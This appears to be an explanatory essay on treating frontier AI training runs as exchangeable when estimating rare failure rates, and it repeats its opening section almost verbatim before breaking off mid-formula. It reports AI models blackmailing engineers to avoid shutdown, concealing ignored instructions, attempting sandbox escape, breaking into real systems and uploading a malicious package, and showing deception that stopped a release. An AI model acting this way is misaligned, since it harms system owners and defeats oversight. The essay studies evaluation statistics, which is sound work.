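# Can frontier AI training runs be treated as exchangeable draws from a population of runs?

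## What does it mean to treat training runs as exchangeable?

A training run is one execution, from start to finish, of the process that produces a large language model. The process usually has two parts. During pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, and the result is a base model. Post-training then shapes how the base model behaves through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on ratings of answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that succeed at a task. A run's recipe is everything its developers choose: data, architecture, size, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and training stages.

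A training recipe leaves the network's starting weights and the order of the data to a random number generator. The seed is the number that fixes the generator's output, so two runs of one recipe with different seeds give two different models. Several runs that differ only in their seed make up a seed sweep. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) evaluates nine small runs from a public suite called PolyPythias: three with a new overall seed, three with a new data order and three with new initial weights. At the low point of a dip during training, one run scored 14.7% on a two-way choice and another 36.3%, where guessing would score 50%. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites work in which image classifiers and small language models diverged even with every seed fixed, because some low-level computations can give different results when repeated.

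The failure rate of a model is the probability that it produces a specified bad behaviour on a random prompt from a specified distribution. Evaluators can estimate it by sending the model prompts and counting the failures, unless failures are too rare to show up in an affordable test or the model does not exist yet. Repeating the training to see how the rate varies is rarely an option, because a frontier run, meaning one at the largest scale of its time, is usually too expensive to do twice. Evaluators are then left with the record of other runs. The standard statistical way to use such a record is a hierarchical model, which relies on a judgement called exchangeability.

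### The two-level model

Suppose evaluators have tested several trained models. Run j gave yⱼ failures in nⱼ prompts, and its true failure rate, which nobody observes directly, is pⱼ. The model has two lines:

yⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

logit pⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

The first line describes testing, where each prompt independently produces a failure with probability pⱼ. The second describes how pⱼ varies between runs. The logit, or log-odds, of p is log(p / (1 − p)). For small p it is almost the same as log p, so a step of 1 on this scale multiplies a rare failure rate by about 2.7. The median run has log-odds μ, and the log-odds vary between runs with standard deviation τ (variance τ²). If τ is zero, all runs share one failure rate and the analyst can add up their counts. If τ is very large, one run's results give almost no information about another's failure rate, so the analyst must estimate each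 rate from that run's results alone.

Between these extremes the model pulls each run's estimate towards the common mean. Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, derives the rule for normally distributed measurements, and it carries over approximately to log-odds. The estimate is a weighted average of the run's own result and the common mean, and the run's own result gets the weight

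w = τ² / (τ² + s²),

where s² is the sampling variance of that result, roughly 1/y + 1/(n − y). A short test makes s² large and the pull strong.

Suppose the median run in a population fails on 1% of prompts, and two runs both show a raw failure rate of 4%, run A with 4 failures in 100 prompts and run B with 40 in 1,000. The estimates for the two runs depend on τ as follows.

| τ | Estimate for run A | Estimate for run B |
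|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 4.0% |

At τ = 0.5, four failures in a hundred could easily be bad luck in a fairly ordinary run, so the estimate drops by half. Forty failures in a thousand are much harder to explain by luck.

In practice the analyst has to estimate μ and τ from the same runs. A tutorial from Stan, a statistical software project, does this kind of estimation with the batting records of eighteen baseball players who each had 45 turns at bat early in the 1970 season. Roberto Clemente had 18 hits, a raw rate of 0.40, and the two-level model pulled this toward the common rate of about 0.26, to 0.29. The model also estimated 0.29 for Frank Robinson, who had 17 hits. Over the rest of the season Robinson hit 0.298 and Clemente 0.346, so the pull was about right for Robinson and too strong for Clemente. With only eighteen players, the estimate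 of τ was 0.17 and its 80% interval covered a tenfold range, from 0.03 to 0.32.

Researchers already fit this statistical model to training runs. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) applies it to models retrained with reinforcement learning. The paper treats each retraining run as the unit of analysis, so a thousand prompts to one model still count as one run, and it estimates τ only where there are at least eight runs.

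For a run without any test results, w is zero and the prediction is the population distribution, which is centred on μ with spread τ, made somewhat wider because μ and τ are estimates. Testing more of the old runs narrows the uncertainty about μ but doesn't reduce τ, which measures how much runs differ.

### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

It is the second line of the model that lets a result from one run bear on another, since it puts every run's log-odds in one distribution. Exchangeability is the usual justification for it. Write θⱼ for logit pⱼ. The θs are exchangeable if their joint probability stays the same when their labels are permuted, so that for three runs

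p(θ₁, θ₂, θ₃) = p(θ₃, θ₁, θ₂),

and likewise for every other reordering. Someone who accepts this gives the same odds to "run 1 fails once in 100 prompts and run 2 once in 1,000" as to the reverse. Bernardo describes it as the judgement that the labels are uninformative. His example is a drug trial. If patients got different doses, and some were men and some women, one would hesitate to call all their responses exchangeable, but within a group of the same sex, dose and ethnicity the judgement is often reasonable.

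The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out what follows from the judgement. If a sequence of quantities is exchangeable, and one could extend it indefinitely and keep it exchangeable, then its joint probability must have the form

p(θ₁, …, θₖ) = ∫ f(θ₁ | φ) × … × f(θₖ | φ) p(φ) dφ.

It is as if someone first drew an unknown φ from the distribution p(φ), then drew each θ independently from the same distribution f, whose shape is determined by φ. In the two-level model, φ is the pair μ and τ, and f is the normal distribution. De Finetti's original theorem covered only yes-or-no events, and others later extended it.

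The theorem guarantees that some f exists, but it doesn't specify f or, as Bernardo stresses, p(φ). The normal curve on the log-odds scale is therefore an extra assumption. With beta distributions on the players' hit rates instead, the Stan estimate for Clemente was 0.32 rather than 0.29 from the same data.

De Finetti's theorem requires a sequence that can be extended indefinitely, which exchangeability alone doesn't guarantee. Suppose a developer trains two models and learns that exactly one of them contains a backdoor, with no hint as to which. The two are exchangeable, but they are not independent draws given any hidden φ, because if one model is clean, the other must have the backdoor. A third model can't be added so that every pair still contains exactly one backdoored model, since at least two of the three must have the same result. De Finetti's form still holds approximately for a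 finite set that belongs to a much longer exchangeable sequence. The number of frontier runs will always be finite, so applying the theorem to them means imagining further runs that are just as hard to tell apart in advance.

Exchangeability is weaker than independence, and it is useful because it allows one run's result to inform predictions about another. Suppose a training recipe is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and that 1 run in 10 fails a certain safety test if the recipe is sound, but 9 in 10 fail if it is flawed. Before any results, each run has a 50% chance of failing. If the first run fails, the probability that the recipe is flawed rises to 90%, and the second run's chance of failing rises to 82%. The runs are exchangeable because their order makes no difference, but they are not independent. If they were, the second run's chance of failing would have stayed at 50%.

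Treating runs as exchangeable doesn't require that anyone sampled them from a population of runs. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, call this sampling interpretation a common mistake in medicine, where researchers use the same model to combine the results of clinical trials. Researchers design each trial in light of earlier ones, so nobody could seriously call the trials a random sample. Frontier runs aren't a random sample either, because developers study the last model before they plan the next. Higgins and colleagues take exchangeability to mean that the effects may well differ but that one cannot say beforehand which will be larger. They see a substantial philosophical advantage in not needing a sampling mechanism.

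The objection that the units are obviously different dates back to at least 1972, when the statistician Oscar Kempthorne asked whether an exchangeable prior for schools was realistic, given how widely schools differ. In a blog post titled *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), Andrew Gelman replies that Kempthorne was wrong to take "exchangeable" to mean "identical". The parameter τ measures differences between units, and known differences can enter the model as predictors. Gelman and colleagues write more bluntly, in a textbook quoted in University of Helsinki lecture notes, that "ignorance implies exchangeability".

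Whether runs are exchangeable therefore depends on what the person judging them knows. An outsider who knows only that a laboratory trained five models may well treat them as exchangeable. An engineer who knows that the fifth was ten times larger and learned from different data cannot do so without setting that knowledge aside. At most, the engineer can call the runs conditionally exchangeable, meaning exchangeable after an adjustment for size and data. One commenter on Gelman's post defends choosing to leave information out, arguing that a reader who hears only that a trial comes from a certain database can treat it as exchangeable with every other trial there. This is coherent, but I expect few people would want to do this for a frontier run, because it leaves out much of what they would want to ask about.

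## What does it mean to treat training runs as exchangeable?

A training run is one execution of a training process from start to finish, and it produces a large language model. The process usually has two parts. During pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, producing a base model. Post-training then shapes the base model's behavior through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on ratings of answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that succeed at a task. A run's recipe is everything its developers choose: data, architecture, size, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and training stages.

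A recipe leaves the network's starting weights and the order of the data to a random number generator. The seed is the number that fixes the generator's output, so two runs of one recipe with different seeds produce different models. A set of runs that differ only in their seed is called a seed sweep. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) evaluates nine small runs from a public suite called PolyPythias, three with a new overall seed, three with a new data order and three with new initial weights. At the low point of a dip during training, one run scored 14.7% on a two-way choice and another scored 36.3%, where guessing would score 50%. Runs can also differ when their seeds are the same. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites work in which image classifiers and small language models diverged with every seed fixed, in some cases because low-level computations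 did not give the same result twice.

A model's failure rate is the probability that it produces a specified bad behaviour on a random prompt from a specified distribution. Evaluators can estimate it by running the model on such prompts and counting the failures, but not when failures are too rare to show up in an affordable test or when the model does not exist yet. They can rarely repeat the training to see how the rate varies, because a frontier run, meaning one at the largest scale of its time, costs so much that developers normally do it once. They therefore have to rely on the record of other runs. The standard way to use that record is a hierarchical statistical model, which rests on a judgement called exchangeability.

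### The two-level model

Suppose evaluators have tested several trained models. Run j gave yⱼ failures in nⱼ prompts, and its true failure rate, which nobody observes directly, is pⱼ. The model has two lines:

yⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

logit pⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

The first line describes testing, where each prompt independently produces a failure with probability pⱼ. The second describes how failure rates vary across runs, using the logit, or log-odds, of p, which is log(p / (1 − p)). For small p this is almost the same as log p, so an increase of 1 on this scale multiplies a rare failure rate by about 2.7. The median run has log-odds μ, and τ² is the between-run variance, with τ its standard deviation. If τ is zero, all runs share one failure rate and the analyst can add up their counts. If τ is very large, the runs are effectively unrelated, and the analyst must estimate each run's failure rate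 from its own results alone.

Between these extremes the model pulls each run's estimate towards the common mean. Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, gives the rule for normally distributed measurements, and it carries over approximately to log-odds. The estimate is a weighted average of the run's own result and the common mean, and the run's own result gets the weight

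w = τ² / (τ² + s²),

where s² is the sampling variance of that result, roughly 1/y + 1/(n − y). A short test makes s² large and the pull strong.

Suppose the median run in a population fails on 1% of prompts, and two runs each had a raw failure rate of 4%. Run A failed on 4 of 100 prompts, and run B failed on 40 of 1,000. The estimates depend on τ as follows.

| τ | Estimate for run A | Estimate for run B |
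|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 4.0% |

At τ = 0.5, the estimate drops by half after four failures in a hundred, because a fairly ordinary run could easily produce that many through bad luck. Forty failures in a thousand are much harder to explain by luck.

In practice the analyst has to estimate μ and τ from the same runs. A tutorial from Stan, a statistical software project, does this with the batting records of eighteen baseball players who each had 45 at-bats early in the 1970 season. Roberto Clemente had 18 hits, a raw rate of 0.40, and the two-level model pulled this toward the common rate of about 0.26, giving an estimate of 0.29. Frank Robinson, with 17 hits, was also estimated at 0.29. Over the rest of the season Robinson hit 0.298 and Clemente 0.346, so the estimate was about right for Robinson but too low for Clemente. With only eighteen players,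 the spread between them, τ, was estimated at 0.17 with an 80% interval from 0.03 to 0.32, a tenfold range.

Researchers already fit this model to training runs. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) applies it to repeated reinforcement learning runs and estimates τ only where there are at least eight runs. It treats the retraining run as the unit of analysis, so a thousand prompts to one trained model still count as one run.

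For a run without any test results, w is zero and the prediction is the population distribution, centred on μ with a spread somewhat larger than τ because μ and τ are estimates. Testing the old runs more thoroughly narrows the uncertainty about μ but does not reduce τ, which measures how much runs differ.

### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

It is the second line of the model that lets a result from one run bear on another, since it puts every run's log-odds in one distribution. Exchangeability is the usual justification for it. Write θⱼ for logit pⱼ. The θs are exchangeable if their joint probability stays the same however one permutes their labels, so that for three runs

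p(θ₁, θ₂, θ₃) = p(θ₃, θ₁, θ₂),

and likewise for every other reordering. Someone who accepts this gives the same odds to "run 1 fails once in 100 prompts and run 2 once in 1,000" as to the reverse. Bernardo describes it as the judgement that the labels are uninformative, and illustrates it with responses to a drug. If people got different doses, and some were men and some women, one would hesitate to call all their responses exchangeable, but within a group of the same sex, dose and ethnicity the judgement is often reasonable.

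The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out what follows from the judgement. If a sequence of quantities is exchangeable, and one could extend it indefinitely and keep it exchangeable, then its joint probability must have the form

p(θ₁, …, θₖ) = ∫ f(θ₁ | φ) × … × f(θₖ | φ) p(φ) dφ.

The θs behave as if someone first drew an unknown φ from p(φ), then drew each θ independently from the same distribution f, whose shape φ determines. In the two-level model, φ is the pair μ and τ, and f is the normal distribution. De Finetti's original theorem covered only yes-or-no events, but others later extended it.

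The theorem guarantees that some f exists but generally does not determine which one, and Bernardo stresses that it never supplies p(φ) either. The normal curve on the log-odds scale is therefore an extra assumption. Using beta distributions for the players' hit rates instead, in Stan, changed Clemente's estimate from 0.29 to 0.32 on the same data.

De Finetti's theorem requires that the exchangeable sequence can be extended indefinitely, a condition that is easy to overlook. Suppose a developer trains two models and learns that exactly one contains a backdoor, but not which one. The two are exchangeable. Yet no hidden φ could make them independent draws from the same distribution, because if one model is clean, the other must have the backdoor. A third model couldn't be added so that every pair contained exactly one backdoored model, because at least two of the three would have the same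 result. De Finetti's form still holds approximately for a finite set that belongs to a much longer exchangeable sequence. The number of frontier runs will always be finite, so applying the theorem to them means imagining further runs that are just as hard to tell apart in advance.

Exchangeability is weaker than independence because it allows one run's result to change what we expect from the next. Suppose a recipe is equally likely to be sound, in which case 1 run in 10 fails a certain safety test, or flawed, in which case 9 in 10 do. Before any results, each run has a 50% chance of failing. If the first run fails, the recipe is 90% likely to be flawed, and the second run's chance of failing rises to 82%. The runs are exchangeable because their order makes no difference, but they are not independent, because the second run's chance would then have stayed at 50% whatever happened to the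 first.

In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) take exchangeability to mean that effects may well differ but that one cannot say beforehand which will be larger. This does not require that anyone sampled the effects from a population, which they see as a substantial philosophical advantage. In medicine, where models of this kind combine the results of clinical trials, they call the assumption of such sampling a common misinterpretation. Researchers design each trial in the light of earlier ones, so nobody could seriously describe the trials as a random sample. The same is true of frontier runs, because developers study the last model before they plan the next.

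Units can differ and still be treated as exchangeable. In 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne questioned whether an exchangeable prior for schools was realistic, given how widely schools differ. Andrew Gelman replied in a 2022 blog post, *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling*, that Kempthorne was wrong to take "exchangeable" to mean "identical". The parameter τ measures differences between units, and the model can include known differences as predictors. A textbook by Gelman and colleagues, quoted in lecture notes from the University of Helsinki, states the general point more bluntly: "ignorance implies exchangeability".

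Whether runs can be treated as exchangeable therefore depends on what the person judging knows about them. An outsider who knows only that a laboratory trained five models may well treat them as exchangeable. An engineer who knows that the fifth was ten times larger and learned from different data can do so only by setting that knowledge aside. Otherwise, the engineer can at most call the runs conditionally exchangeable, meaning exchangeable after adjusting for size and data. One commenter on Gelman's post defends choosing to leave information out, arguing that a reader who hears only that a trial comes from a certain database can treat it as exchangeable with every other trial there. This is coherent, but it suits frontier runs poorly because size and data are among the first things anyone would ask about.

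Another commenter points out that assuming exchangeability commits the analyst in advance to ignoring order. If twelve of 24 yes-or-no results are yes, the prediction for the next result must be the same whether the yeses were scattered or came in a single block. Frontier runs have an order in time, and developers try to make each model fail less often than the one before. A plain exchangeable model cannot capture a steady trend like that.

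Estimating τ gives some protection against pooling unlike things. Gelman argues that if the parameters are truly unrelated, they will probably lie far apart, so the estimate of τ will be large and the parameter estimates will be pulled together only slightly. But τ is estimated from test results, and an untested run has none. If that run differs in kind from the others, nothing in the calculation will increase τ to allow for it.

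### Three layers of randomness

Two measured failure rates can differ for three reasons, and it matters which of them a given number for τ includes.

One source of variation is the sampling of answers from a single model. The number of failures changes when the same model gets a fresh batch of prompts. This is the binomial line, and its effect shrinks as the test grows. Most error bars on benchmark scores cover only this variation. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compute theirs by resampling test questions, and they note that the result is conditional on the trained model and leaves out variation from training. They consider this reasonable when the question is about the particular model that people will deploy, and add that repeating the training is impractical because one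 fit can take weeks. They are right about the deployed model, because evaluators who can send it enough prompts to see the failure many times hardly need other runs.

Next come differences between runs of one recipe, which no number of extra prompts will average away. The last source is differences between recipes. Someone who has a single run from each of twenty recipes sees these two mixed together. As *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* notes, telling a pretraining run apart from its data recipe takes at least two runs of that recipe. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, had the luxury of small models and trained 72 of them, three seeds for each of 24 training conditions. Their statistical model has a mean for every condition, a normally distributed shift for every run and another for every test item, so it can keep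 the layers apart. (They measured grammatical judgements, not safety failures.)

On the log-odds scale, if τ_seed is the standard deviation across runs of one recipe and τ_recipe is the standard deviation across the recipes' averages, then the variance for a new run of a new recipe is τ² = τ_seed² + τ_recipe². A seed sweep measures only τ_seed because it repeats a single recipe.

Which of the two is larger seems to depend on the case. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the seed. The spread between seeds exceeded the effect of every change to data or recipe in the study, and confirming even the largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would have taken about 11 seeds per condition. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports the opposite for reinforcement learning on programming tasks. With three seeds for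 each of three training settings, at 7 and 32 billion parameters, the standard deviation of failure rates across seeds was much smaller than the gaps between settings. Neither study gives a precise estimate of τ_seed for its own set-up, because with three runs and normal variation, a 95% interval for a standard deviation runs from about half the observed value to six times it.

### Why τ matters for rare failures

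Suppose the median run fails once in 100,000 prompts. At rates this low, the log-odds nearly equal the logarithm of the rate, so the mean rate across runs is the median times exp(τ²/2), and the 95th percentile is the median times exp(1.645τ).

| τ | Mean, as a multiple of the median | 95th percentile, as a multiple of the median | Share of all failures from the worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
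| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 5 | 26% |
| 2 | 7 | 27 | 64% |

The last column assumes that every model answers the same number of prompts. At τ = 2, one run in twenty fails more often than about once in 3,700 prompts, and those runs account for most of the harm. About five runs in six have a failure rate below the mean. A developer whose past models were all fine could therefore be drawing from a population with an alarming average failure rate.

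Rates of common failures vary by a smaller factor across runs, because a rate cannot exceed 100%. With a median of 30% and τ = 1, the 95th percentile is 69%, a little more than double the median.

A modest test doesn't help much either. If the median run is given 1,000 prompts, there is a 99% chance of seeing no failure. For the run at the 95th percentile with τ = 2, the chance is still 76%. Because a clean result barely distinguishes the two runs, the estimate depends heavily on μ and τ, and an error in τ directly affects it.

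An average can hide how much effects vary between trials. Higgins and colleagues compared eight real trials, whose effects had no detectable spread, with 80 invented trials whose effects varied widely. They constructed the invented trials so that both sets had the same mean effect, with the same standard error.

The multiples in the table also assume a normal distribution. Higgins and colleagues note that without any assumption about shape, one can say only that at least 95% of true effects lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the mean. With τ = 1, that range extends to rates 87 times the central one, compared with 7 times for the usual two-sided 95% range of a normal distribution.

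Mistaking one layer for another causes similar errors. If τ_seed is 0.5 and τ_recipe is 2, a perfect seed sweep would put the 95th percentile at 2.3 times the median, but the actual 95th percentile for a new recipe is about 30 times the median.

Testing a single run, however thoroughly, gives one value of logit p and no information about how much a second run's value would differ. If a developer trains a model only once, τ has to come from other runs or from someone's judgement, and the other runs available are mostly smaller, older or only partial repeats of the training.

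## What population could a frontier run belong to?

Estimating a finished model's failure rate requires neither a population of runs nor a value for τ. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 20 ≈ 3. So 10,000 prompts without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 0.03%.

Developers who monitor real use can measure very low rates directly. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview sometimes got around technical obstacles by ignoring instructions. Automated monitoring found that it was dishonest about this, or tried to make it harder to notice, in fewer than two in a million completions (0.0002%). Even with no failures, an evaluator would need 1.5 million independent completions to set a bound that low.

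The bound covers only the kind of prompt the testers used. In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the internet was real. When Anthropic simulated such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of attempts. A record of earlier training runs wouldn't have filled this gap, because nobody had tested the earlier models on such an exercise either.

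A developer deciding whether to start a training run is judging a model that does not exist yet, so it needs evidence from other runs. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while staff gathered evidence from smaller ones. Developers may have to make such judgements routinely, since OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A retrained successor raises the same problem, because the existing test results come from a different model.

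The remaining case is a finished model with a failure too rare to test for. Bounding the failure rate at one in 100 million takes 300 million prompts without a failure.

### Three populations, three values of τ

The narrowest population consists of reruns of one recipe with different seeds. Its spread, τ_seed, measures how differently the model could have turned out by chance. A lab's successive models form a wider population, in which the recipe changes as well. This is the natural choice for forecasting the lab's next model. The widest population is all frontier models from all labs, which might suit a regulator writing a rule for developers who have not yet trained anything. Its τ also includes differences between labs in data, methods and staff.

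Even within one lab, τ depends heavily on which models the analyst counts. Anthropic ran its simulated exercise on eight models. The shares of attempts with a severely harmful action, in Anthropic's order (roughly oldest to newest), were 21%, 27%, 22%, 39%, 82% (Mythos 5), 12%, 31% and 33%. Treating each set of models below as draws from one normal distribution on the log-odds scale gives these predictions for one further model.

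| Models included | Standard deviation of log-odds | 95% range for the next model |
|---|---|---|
| The four before Mythos 5 | 0.4 | 8% to 60% |
| All eight | 1.0 | 3% to 86% |
| All except Mythos 5 | 0.5 | 8% to 56% |

An analyst with only the first four results would have given Mythos 5 a range that it then exceeded by a wide margin. Whether to keep Mythos 5 in the population afterwards makes the difference between a usable forecast and a nearly empty one. (The comparison is a little unfair to Mythos 5. Anthropic designed the exercise to recreate what that model had done, so it was always likely to stand out.)

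Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek says it arises when we can classify an event in several ways and its probability changes with the classification. It is usually an objection to frequentism, which defines probability as frequency within a class, but Hájek argues that versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations face it too. So a Bayesian who calls μ and τ descriptions of belief still has to decide whether to think of the next model as a Claude model, a very large model or a model trained with a particular set of rewards.

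In *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (1981), the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick showed that the choice of population can reverse a conclusion. In their example, 20 of 40 treated patients recover, compared with 16 of 40 untreated ones, so the treatment seems to help. But among men, 60% recover with treatment and 70% without it, and among women, 20% recover with it and 30% without. Most of the treated patients are men, who recover more often whether or not they are treated. The table can't show a doctor which past patients a new patient is exchangeable with, so for Lindley and Novick, the doctor has to judge that before making an inference.

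### Exchangeable through ignorance

The best argument for pooling frontier runs is that runs can differ and still be exchangeable for an analyst who doesn't know how the differences affect the outcome. One model may have learned from more computer code and another from more chemistry, and the analyst may have no idea which raises the failure rate. In *Exchangeability and Data Analysis* (1993), David Draper and colleagues connect the judgement of exchangeability to everyday statistical work, where analysts look for units similar enough to treat alike. On this view, a critic of pooling must name a difference between the runs and say how it matters.

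*Bayesian Data Analysis*, the textbook by Gelman and colleagues, has an example that shows both the strength and the limit of this argument. A reader learns the 1981 divorce rates of seven unnamed American states, which lie between 5.4 and 7.8 per thousand people, and has to predict the rate in an eighth. With no other information, the eight states are exchangeable, and about 6.5 is a sensible guess. If the reader then learns that all eight are in the Mountain West, but not which is which, they are still exchangeable, though anyone who remembers Nevada's liberal divorce laws will now allow for one very high rate. If the reader learns that the eighth state is Nevada, the states are no longer exchangeable, because its rate is likely to be higher than the others (it was 13.9).

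People predicting a frontier run are nearly always in the position of the reader who knows that the missing state is Nevada, because they know that the run is the newest and often that it is the largest. For example, GPT-6 Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run up to then, which used more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026).

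Not knowing whether a difference between runs raises or lowers the failure rate does not make the runs exchangeable. Exchangeable quantities must all have the same distribution, including its spread. Someone may have no idea whether a model ten times larger will fail more or less often than its predecessors, yet feel sure that its failure rate is more likely to be far from theirs. The large run is then not exchangeable with the others, and the appropriate prediction for it has the same centre but a larger spread.

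### Order and steering

Much of what developers know about their runs concerns the order in which they happened. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed while training was still under way. In fictional scenarios, these models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of their harmlessness training had consisted of chat without tools, so Anthropic changed the training of later models. Claude 4's failures therefore helped cause the lower failure rates of its successors.

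Lessons from one run can also change what a test measures in the next. Anthropic trained two production models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios similar to the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 then had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. A low score therefore doesn't mean the same thing for Sonnet 4.5 as for Opus 4.5, and pooling their scores mixes two different quantities.

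An analyst can check against data whether order matters. Anthropic also measured how often the same eight models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to contain them. In the same order as before, the rates were 56%, 70%, 48%, 35%, 59%, 26%, 15% and 0%. The newer model has the lower rate in 24 of the 28 possible pairs. If all orderings were equally likely, a decline at least that consistent would appear in only about 1 ordering in 140. In the cybersecurity exercise, the newer model has the lower rate in only 10 of the 28 pairs. The same runs can therefore look exchangeable for one kind of failure and clearly not for another.

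OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports an even sharper change between two models, in a test based on an incident in which agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. OpenAI had worked on this kind of behaviour between the two models, so few people there would have thought the reverse result equally likely.

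Assuming a steady downward trend instead of exchangeability would also be a mistake. Anthropic scored eleven models for biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify what the model is doing. Scores ran from 1 to 10, with lower being better. The older models averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos Preview averaged 2.4, but the next Mythos model, Mythos 5, went back up to about 4, so a projection of continued improvement would have been wrong. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 then averaged 1.7 and 1.6. Anthropic concludes that the behaviour has generally decreased over time and suspects that better training environments are responsible.

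Developers also intervene during a run. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and began applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training. It restarted the large run on August 28 under new safety and security requirements. A month later, Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company had again paused training its most advanced models.

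Even a rerun of one recipe is hard to define when developers intervene during training. If they change the rewards because of something they noticed, they might have noticed something else in a run with another seed and made a different change. One could define the recipe to include the developers' rules for intervening, but much of how they decide is judgement that nobody has written down.

Steering probably also affects τ unevenly. Developers correct whatever their monitors flag, which makes runs more alike on the monitored failures, but they don't deliberately reduce the spread on other failures. A small τ for a closely monitored failure is therefore weak evidence that τ is small for an unmonitored one.

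### Selection

The models that outsiders can test have already passed a filter. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do. Its training run belongs in any population of OpenAI's runs, but an analyst who collects results from released models will miss it. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes another filter, an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use.

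Withholding the worst runs lowers both the average failure rate and the apparent spread between runs. Suppose the log-odds of failure are normally distributed across runs with standard deviation τ = 1, and a developer withholds the worst fifth. The standard deviation among the released models is then 0.76. An analyst who fits a normal distribution to the released models' log-odds would estimate the 95th percentile of the failure odds at about 2.5 times the median for all runs. The true figure is 5.2 times.

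Whether this is an error depends on which models are of interest. Someone who wants to know about the next model on public sale should use the filtered population, as long as the developer keeps the same standards. Staff who work with models before release need the unfiltered population, or one with a weaker filter, because public results would badly mislead them.

The filter also works only on failures the developer measures, and even then it can let a worse model through. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first included some early alignment environments, which are training tasks meant to teach the model to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for giving up when something legitimately blocks a task. The second left them out and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within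 the run-to-run variance Anthropic had seen before. Staff found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks that removing the environments was a mistake and probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned.

Here a developer based a real decision on something like τ, but the comparison was weak. Even with perfect testing, the difference between two single runs of one recipe has a standard deviation of √2 × τ, so 95% of such differences fall within about 2.8τ. With τ = 0.5, one run could have up to four times the rare-failure rate of the other and still be within that range. A change in the recipe that doubled the failure rate would easily pass as ordinary variation. The variance between runs can therefore show that a difference could be luck, but not that the two recipes are equally safe. The engineers also knew that the two versions differed in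 training meant to affect this behaviour, which was a reason not to treat them as exchangeable.

### Shared ancestry

Exchangeability requires every pair of runs to be equally alike, so that one run's result is equally informative about each of the others. Frontier runs fail this condition because some are more closely related than others. A lab reuses data and code across its runs, and it may build several models on one base model. An outsider can't tell from version numbers which models share a base.

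Models also help to train their successors. Anthropic writes in its April 2026 update that training future models on a wide range of Mythos Preview's outputs often transfers its propensities to them. In the work by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude itself drafted and rewrote many of the training examples. The trained model misbehaved in about 1% of test scenarios when the final rewriting step was included and in 19% when it was left out. GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant part in supervising training. If a supervising model consistently misses some kind of failure, the models it supervises may all acquire it.

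Models from different labs share some ancestry because they are trained on much of the same public writing. Models from several companies have resorted to blackmail in fictional dilemmas. Anthropic traces this behaviour in Claude to pretraining, and Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the models learned it from science fiction about misbehaving AIs. Treating all frontier models as one population is much more reasonable for a failure that comes from shared writing than for one that comes from a flawed reward in one lab's reinforcement learning.

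Family ties reduce what a long list of models can reveal about runs in general. If k runs come from one lineage and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is only as informative about the wider population as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

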